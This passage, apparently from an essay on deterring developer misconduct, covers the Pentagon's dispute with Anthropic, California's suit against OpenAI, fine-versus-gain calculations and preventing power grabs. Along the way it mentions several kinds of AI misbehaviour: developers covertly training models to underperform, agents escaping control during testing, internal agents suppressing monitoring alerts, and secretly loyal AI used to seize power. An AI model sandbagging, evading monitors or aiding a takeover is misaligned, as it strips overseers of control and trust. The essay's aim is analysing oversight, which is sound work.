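The public record doesn't show Anthropic departing from any stated duty. The closest thing to an accusation was that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

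The sequence of events looks more like pressure to change a contract. Hegseth made the threat before the refusal and attached it to a deadline for accepting new terms. The day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." It would be odd to write that to a company if one thought it might sabotage military software.

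The appeals court's ruling contradicts this reading less than it may seem to. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority as saying that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the Pentagon thought it had paid for. Such manipulation would be serious shirking, but it had not happened. The majority upheld the label as a precaution, while Lin concluded that the precaution was a pretext for punishment.

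The majority's reasoning would also apply to other AI developers. At the oral argument, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model of that kind. If unpredictability justifies excluding a supplier, it would justify excluding OpenAI too. The remaining reason for treating Anthropic differently was the Pentagon's distrust of the company, which grew out of the dispute over terms.

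Punishing open refusal may also encourage the hidden resistance that the Pentagon feared. Suppose another developer dislikes a military use. It can say so during negotiations and risk the treatment Anthropic received, or it can sign and then quietly train its next model to perform badly at that task. If it expects a penalty of 10 for refusing openly and a 20 percent chance of the same penalty for sabotaging the model, the expected penalty for sabotage is only 2. The Pentagon has thus made honesty carry the larger expected penalty, though most companies would still not sabotage a model, because they want to keep their word or their reputation.

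### How substitutes changed the price

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. His threat was more credible than Clinton's threats against Powell would have been, because the Pentagon could replace a supplier by signing a contract with another.

Replacing Claude still took time. Trump allowed six months for it, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the move was nearly complete. Some contractors had to rebuild products that relied on Claude. The substitutes were also weaker for some tasks. In April, while the litigation continued, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, and agencies including the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it.

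Ending the contract alone would hardly have hurt Anthropic. The contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year, which is about 0.15 percent of annual revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. The share was larger in February, when the company was smaller. Anthropic feared that the order to contractors would cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation and called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

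A government that is a small customer can't punish a large developer much by taking its business elsewhere, which may be why Hegseth also tried to stop other companies from doing business with Anthropic. Employees of two other developers, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, although OpenAI had just gained the Pentagon's business.

### California sues OpenAI

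In its suit, California accuses OpenAI of breaking existing duties, which makes the case closer to punishment for shirking. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit on November 16, 2026, after announcing an investigation in September and serving a subpoena on September 30. The state says OpenAI's poor security practices made the July attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

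Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and a company has no general duty to publish every failed test, so the state would have to show that the omissions made OpenAI's assurances about safety misleading.

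California wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, repayment of money it obtained improperly, and the surrender of profits from the alleged violations. It also asks for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. If each of the 53 or so undisclosed incidents counted as one violation, the penalties against both defendants would come to

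53 × $2,500 × 2 = $265,000

This penalty is trivial for OpenAI. If a court instead counted every misled customer, the penalty for a million customers would be $5 billion. The defendants are the company and the OpenAI Foundation. Holding the Foundation liable gives its directors a reason to supervise the company more closely, but any penalty the Foundation pays comes out of charitable assets.

OpenAI's spokesman said that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major lab has found, and pointed to the detailed reports it had published since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta uses some of these reports against the company, including an October disclosure that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. This creates a problem like the one with Kruse, because companies may write fewer candid reports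 if they see them used as evidence. California can reduce that risk by seeking heavy penalties for what OpenAI concealed and light ones for what it volunteered.

In early December the suit was less than three weeks old, and no court had tested its allegations. The suit shows other developers that California is willing to sue, but they can't yet infer much else from it about their own chances of punishment.

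### Fines against revenue

The developer in the earlier example saves $280 million by skipping a month of safety tests, and this gain can be compared with the maximum legal fines. If the chance of detection is 50 percent and the chance of punishment after detection is also 50 percent, the expected cost is a quarter of the fine.

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek them. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table applies these limits to a company with annual revenue of $67.2 billion, four times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

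| Law | Maximum fine | Expected cost | Gain from skipping the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law, one violation | $2,500 | $625 | $280 million |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $250,000 | $280 million |
| EU AI Act | about $2 billion | about $504 million | $280 million |

The company would earn enough to cover the maximum SB 53 fine of $1 million in about eight minutes. Even if punishment were certain, the fine would not outweigh a gain of $280 million, so better monitoring can't make it an effective deterrent. A developer might still comply to protect its reputation, or because a violation would help someone suing it over something worse.

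The EU's maximum fine is large enough to deter in this example, and would be as long as the combined chance of detection and punishment stayed above about 14 percent. But the maximum is a percentage of the previous financial year's turnover, so it lags behind the current turnover of companies growing this fast. If last year's turnover was only $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million and the expected cost is $75 million, about a quarter of the gain. The Commission's enforcement powers are also new, so developers have to guess whether it would ever impose the maximum.

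The Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. If Europe supplied a fifth of the company's revenue, losing all of that revenue for a month would cost the company about $1.12 billion, the penalty needed in the example. Customers could often use an older model, so the loss would be smaller. But customers would also be hurt, and a regulator might hesitate to cut off thousands of businesses to punish one developer. SB 53 gives California no comparable power to block a model, but the bills before Congress would give one to the federal government.

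### When the punisher can be disabled

All these calculations assume that the punisher will still be able to act after the violation. A successful coup, Feaver's ultimate form of shirking, leaves nobody able to punish the people who carried it out. The same would be true if a developer's leaders used secretly loyal AI systems to seize power, as in Forethought's scenarios.

In such a case the overseers can punish only failed attempts. Leaders who weigh the risks will be deterred if

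chance of success × gain ≤ chance of failure × chance of punishment × penalty

Suppose a successful attempt gains 100 and overseers punish 80 percent of failed attempts. If an attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, a penalty of 125 is enough to deter it. The penalty has to be 1,125 if the chance is 90 percent, and 12,375 if it is 99 percent. As the chance of success approaches 100 percent, the probability of punishment approaches zero and the penalty needed grows without limit.

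Real penalties are also limited, because a company can lose no more than it owns and a person no more than life and liberty. If the worst available penalty is equivalent to 200, deterrence fails once the chance of success passes about 62 percent. Deterrence depends on the leaders' own estimate of that chance, so overconfident founders would be harder to deter than realistic ones.

The harshest possible penalty can do harm. An executive who has already begun the offense, and who expects life in prison if anyone finds out, has little to gain by stopping. Feaver observes that many coups began when civilians tried to punish the military. A government that threatens a nearly uncontrollable developer and then waits may face a similar danger.

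The dismissal of Altman shows on a small scale how people under supervision can remove their supervisors, after which the original sanction no longer applies. Unlike in a coup, Altman and his supporters used lawful pressure, and the directors agreed to go.

### Prevention before the act

If punishment can't be relied on after a successful attempt, overseers have to make success unlikely or catch the preparations while they still have the power to respond. Suppose an attempt would succeed 90 percent of the time if nobody noticed it beforehand, and that it takes six months to prepare. If auditors have a 10 percent chance of discovering the preparations each month, the chance that they miss them throughout is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. The chance of success falls to

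0.9 × 0.53 ≈ 48 percent

This is below the limit of 62 percent, so the same penalty that didn't deter before now does. The auditors don't have to be very good, but they have to start before the preparations are complete. Their chances of catching the plotters also have to be independent from month to month, which they aren't if the plotters control the logs the auditors read each month.

The law can help by punishing the preparations themselves, such as turning off logging during a training run or giving an executive unmonitored access to the strongest model. Either might be harmless in a particular case, but a rule against both would let overseers act while they still controlled the company's staff and computers. Lighter penalties for people who confess early would give a nervous engineer a reason to come forward, which the harshest penalties would remove. Someone the chief executive can't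 dismiss should share the power to halt a model.

A serious weakness of prevention is that it lets the powerful act against people who have done nothing wrong. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic was also preventive, since it rested on the possibility that the company might one day poison its own model. Officials can make that claim about any developer they distrust. General rules are safer than designations aimed at one company, because officials then have to impose the same burden on the developers they like. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers already tested each new version of Claude before the military used it, and Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain why those tests would not have been enough.
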